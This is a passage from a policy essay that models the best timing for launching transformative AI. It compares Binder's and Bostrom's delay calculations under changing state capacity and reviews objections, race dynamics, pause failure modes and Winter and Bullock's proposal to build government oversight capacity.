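| None | 3% | 3.2% | 61 years | 91.1% |
| −4% | 1% | 9.1% | 79 years | 84.0% |
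| −5% | 0.5% | 16.7% | 36 years | 80.3% |
| −5.2% | 0.4% | 20.0% | None | 80.0% |

Falling capacity can therefore lengthen the best delay at first, then reduce it to zero. When r is 5%, the transition risk soon becomes low enough to accept. When r is 1%, each year of waiting reduces that risk by less, but for a long time the reduction still outweighs the background hazard. The best delay peaks at about 80 years, when r is a little under 1.2%, and shrinks quickly as r falls further. At an r of 0.4% or less, waiting isn't worth the background hazard even at the start.

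Even when the best delay is long, waiting may achieve little. When r is 0.5%, waiting 36 years raises the chance of success by only about 0.3 percentage points compared with launching immediately. If the background hazard were 0.125% instead of 0.1%, the best delay would be zero. Nobody can estimate the yearly chance of human extinction that precisely, so in this part of the table we can't really use the model to choose between waiting for decades and not waiting at all.

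Capacity probably affects the background hazard too, since governments contain epidemics and prevent wars. If m doubled to 0.2% while r stayed at 3%, the best delay would fall from 61 years to 39. So a government that is getting worse at everything might have less reason to wait than one that is only getting worse at overseeing AI.

It would also be a mistake to hold g at today's value, because a pause could change it. For the agency in the earlier example, whose capacity grows 2% a year while demand grows 10%, r would be about −0.8%, so the transition would become more dangerous with every year of waiting. But demand is growing that fast largely because AI is advancing. If a pause stopped demand from growing, the agency's capacity would gain 2% a year on demand, r would be 4%, and the best delay would be about 53 years. The current shortfall in oversight is therefore not an argument against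 pausing, and may be an argument for it if the pause stops demand from growing.

### Counting only people alive today

In Binder's model, only humanity's survival matters. Bostrom instead asks what timing would be best for people alive now, and finds much shorter delays optimal. For them, the main danger of waiting is ordinary death. About 170,000 people die each day, and successful superintelligence might cure aging and most diseases.

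The simplest version compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. If a successful launch kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. For a transition risk P, launching increases life expectancy if (1 − P) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any P below about 97%.

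Allowing the launch to wait for safety research gives a formula very close to Binder's:

t = (1 / r) × ln[P(0) × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here m₀ is the yearly chance of dying before the launch, 1/40 or 2.5%, and m₁ is the chance afterward, 1/1,400 or 0.07%. The main change from the example above is that the background hazard is 25 times as large. If the transition risk starts at 20%, the best choice is to launch at once unless r is above about 9.6%, and the best delay is never longer than about 3.3 years, whatever the value of r. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about nine years.

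On this view, slow trends in state capacity make almost no difference to the best date for transformative AI to arrive, because a change of a few percent a year adds up to little over three years.

Bostrom also tests how other assumptions change the best delay. Valuing future years less than present ones usually lengthens the delay, but can shorten it if life after the launch would be much better. Aversion to risk lengthens it somewhat. Giving extra weight to people who are badly off shortens it, since the old and sick are less likely to survive a long wait. Long delays remain best mainly when the initial risk is very high and safety research makes slow but useful progress.

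A more elaborate version separates the time before artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists from a deliberate pause afterward. Before AGI, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which findings will carry over. Once AGI exists, they can test it directly and use it to help with the safety work. Bostrom therefore expects a few weeks or months of very fast safety progress, then perhaps a year of fast progress, and diminishing returns after that. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing AGI quickly, sometimes faster than would happen by default, and then pausing for some months or a few years before deploying it widely.

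Such a pause depends on how capable institutions are at that moment, whatever the trend over previous decades. Bostrom points out that safety tests are valuable only if the people who decide on deployment are willing and able to act on the results. A government with no one who can interpret the tests would waste much of the pause, the most useful time it will have.

Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, strongly objects to the whole exercise. He is a Swedish mathematician who has written about AI risk for years and counts Bostrom among his main influences. He argues that leaving the interests of future generations to later work is itself a choice, and a reckless one if policymakers act on the first half of the analysis. He also argues that most people would refuse to risk everyone's death for a chance of living to 1,000, even at far better odds than the calculations would justify. Finally,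 he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a gamble.

Readers of an online version of the paper raised similar objections. Several said that existing people care whether humanity continues, so an analysis that counts only their own years of healthy life leaves out much of what they want. Another pointed to outcomes worse than extinction, such as a small group using obedient AI to permanently dominate everyone else. Bostrom replied that the view could be part of a reasonable ethics, though he wouldn't defend it as the whole truth. He also argued that voters and governments act more as if they cared about living citizens than about all the people who might ever exist.

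Bostrom is probably right about how governments spend their money, but it doesn't follow that citizens are indifferent to extinction. Someone can care much less about people in the year 3000 than about their own children and still refuse a 20% chance that humanity goes extinct before then. Bostrom does model the chance of life-extending medicine without superintelligence, though another reader complained that the paper neglects it. If such medicine made death rare before superintelligence was launched, the best pause would be longer, and much longer for people who care about the distant future nearly as much as the present.

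### From a trend to a date

Even people who agreed on the trend and on whose interests count would have trouble choosing a date. The calculations above hold only if r stays constant for decades, but forecasts of state capacity based on known plans are more accurate than a no-change assumption only for the first year or two. A government that chose a 61-year delay today would be relying on a guess about what governments will be like in 2087.

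Nobody can choose the date anyway. Tan's *The Suicide Region* starts from the standard result that investors facing uncertainty usually do better to wait. An oil company, for example, might hold off drilling until it has a better idea of the future price. The United States and China are instead speeding up their investment in AI, even though they acknowledge that it could end in catastrophe. Tan explains this with a model of a race in which each side fears that the other will get there first. If Tan is right, a country that waits alone delays transformative AI by much less time than it waits, and may give its rival the lead.

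Governments still influence the pace. Bostrom mentions export controls on chips, taxes on data centers and laws that make it harder to lay off workers. Governments may adopt these policies for reasons unrelated to timing. It would be useful to know whether the delay they cause is good or bad, even if it is only a few months.

A pause would itself need capable governments. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways that one could go wrong, and many are failures of administration:

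- Badly designed rules could produce a lot of paperwork without reducing the danger.
- The work could move to secret programs or to less cooperative countries.
- An exemption for national security could push AI development into the military.
- Computers and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that progress is explosive when it ends.
- Officials could extend a short pause again and again until it becomes permanent.

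An international pause would also need inspectors who could check that the largest AI data centers were idle. A government that can't oversee AI is unlikely to do any of this well. Low capacity may therefore be a reason both to want more time and to expect a government to use it badly. A pause would require the least from governments if the leading developer slowed down voluntarily and used up its lead on safety work. But Bostrom estimates that this lead is only a few months.

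Waiting may not build much capacity unless AI keeps advancing. Britain staffed its AI testing institute because models such as GPT-4 had alarmed and impressed ministers. If AI had stopped improving in 2022, Britain probably wouldn't have done this, and a decade of waiting might have added very little capacity. This favors pausing late, when officials can see what they have to deal with. But a six-month pause is too short to recruit and train a competent team of inspectors from scratch, so governments would have to hire them before the pause.

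A fall in state capacity is a reason for a short delay only if it is temporary. Suppose technical safety progress in the extended model is zero, so that only capacity changes. Capacity starts 12% below normal, about the size of the recent fall in the US federal workforce, and a tenth of the remaining gap closes each year. If the transition risk is 20% at the start, the best delay is about five years, but waiting that long raises the chance of success by little more than a tenth of a percentage point. If the lost capacity never returns, nothing improves with time and the best delay is zero. The US staff cuts would have to damage oversight of AI much more than they reduced the headcount to justify much waiting on their own.

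Finally, an average over all the world's governments is of little use here, because what matters is the trend in the governments that can influence the leading developers. If an American company builds transformative AI within a few years, the competence of American agencies matters most, and better inspectors in Denmark will hardly help. Britain and the EU could still matter through their testing and their control over access to a large market. If it takes several decades, the leading developers might be in other countries. China's Government Effectiveness score has been rising, but its government would use that capacity for its own aims, which many people elsewhere would not share.

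### Preparing without choosing a date

To avoid most of these problems, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose in *Radical Optionality* that governments hold off on heavy regulation of AI for now, but build up the staff, information and legal powers they would need to regulate it well. They assume that transformative AI could arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do or how dangerous it will be, and that a technology with such military importance will eventually need some government oversight. They also assume that the institutions for this oversight take years to build, so governments can't wait until the technology exists.

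This strategy doesn't depend on a forecast of state capacity. In the extended model, doubling capacity would cut a transition risk of 20% to about 14%. With r at 3%, waiting would take nearly 12 years to reduce the risk as much, and the background hazard would add up in the meantime. These figures are as illustrative as the earlier ones, but they show why adding capacity is better than waiting for it.

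Winter and Bullock recommend measures that they think would cost developers very little:

- *Reporting.* Developers would send the government their safety test results and details of their security, and publish what isn't sensitive. Under a rule that the United States proposed and then abandoned, about five companies would have had to send an email every few months.
- *Protection for whistleblowers.* Employees could report a serious danger to a government office even if their company had broken no law.
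- *Rules that are easy to update.* A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent under $6 million on the final training run for the model behind one of the best systems of the time. A regulator could have changed the threshold much faster than a legislature.
- *Hiring ahead of need.* Governments would employ more experts than their current duties require, pay them better, and keep a reserve of people from private companies to call on in an emergency.
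- *Security.* The US government would set voluntary standards to help developers protect their models from theft by foreign spies, and could make them a condition of federal contracts.

They also oppose banning American states from regulating AI if Congress has not yet decided what should replace the state laws. In 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban of this kind from a bill.

The "radical" part of Winter and Bullock's proposal is the budget. They argue that governments should spend an "almost unlimited amount" of money and effort on preparation, because even a 5% chance of improving such an important transition would justify the cost. This goes too far, because only a limited number of people can evaluate a frontier model, and an agency that expanded in a hurry could end up with weak staff and bad habits that last for decades. But the American testing center is so small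 that it could grow a great deal before this became a problem.

A more serious worry is that governments might misuse what they build. An agency with new powers may look for reasons to use them, and a government could turn control over AI against its opponents. Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers off their list because of this risk. They cite the dispute between the Department of War and Anthropic, in which they think the government appears to have used powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish an American company. The ability to test models and understand the results is much harder to abuse than the power to commandeer a company, so it makes sense to start with testing.

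People who think AI is very dangerous complain instead that preparing to regulate isn't regulating. Bullock (2026) describes the aim as being able to regulate transformative systems competently "when and if these systems come into existence". If the first clear sign of danger is a catastrophe, regulation that starts then will be too late, however good the inspectors are. Winter and Bullock reply that a treaty to stop frontier development has no realistic chance of becoming law soon, so its supporters should back preparatory measures in the meantime. That is good tactical advice, but it doesn't show that postponing stricter rules is safe.

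The proposal also relies on governments that may not be able to carry it out, since obstacles such as low pay and slow recruitment have persisted despite years of agreement that they should be fixed. But getting around them for one small organization, as Britain did, takes only a few determined ministers and a modest amount of money, which is much easier to arrange than a worldwide delay of 46 years.
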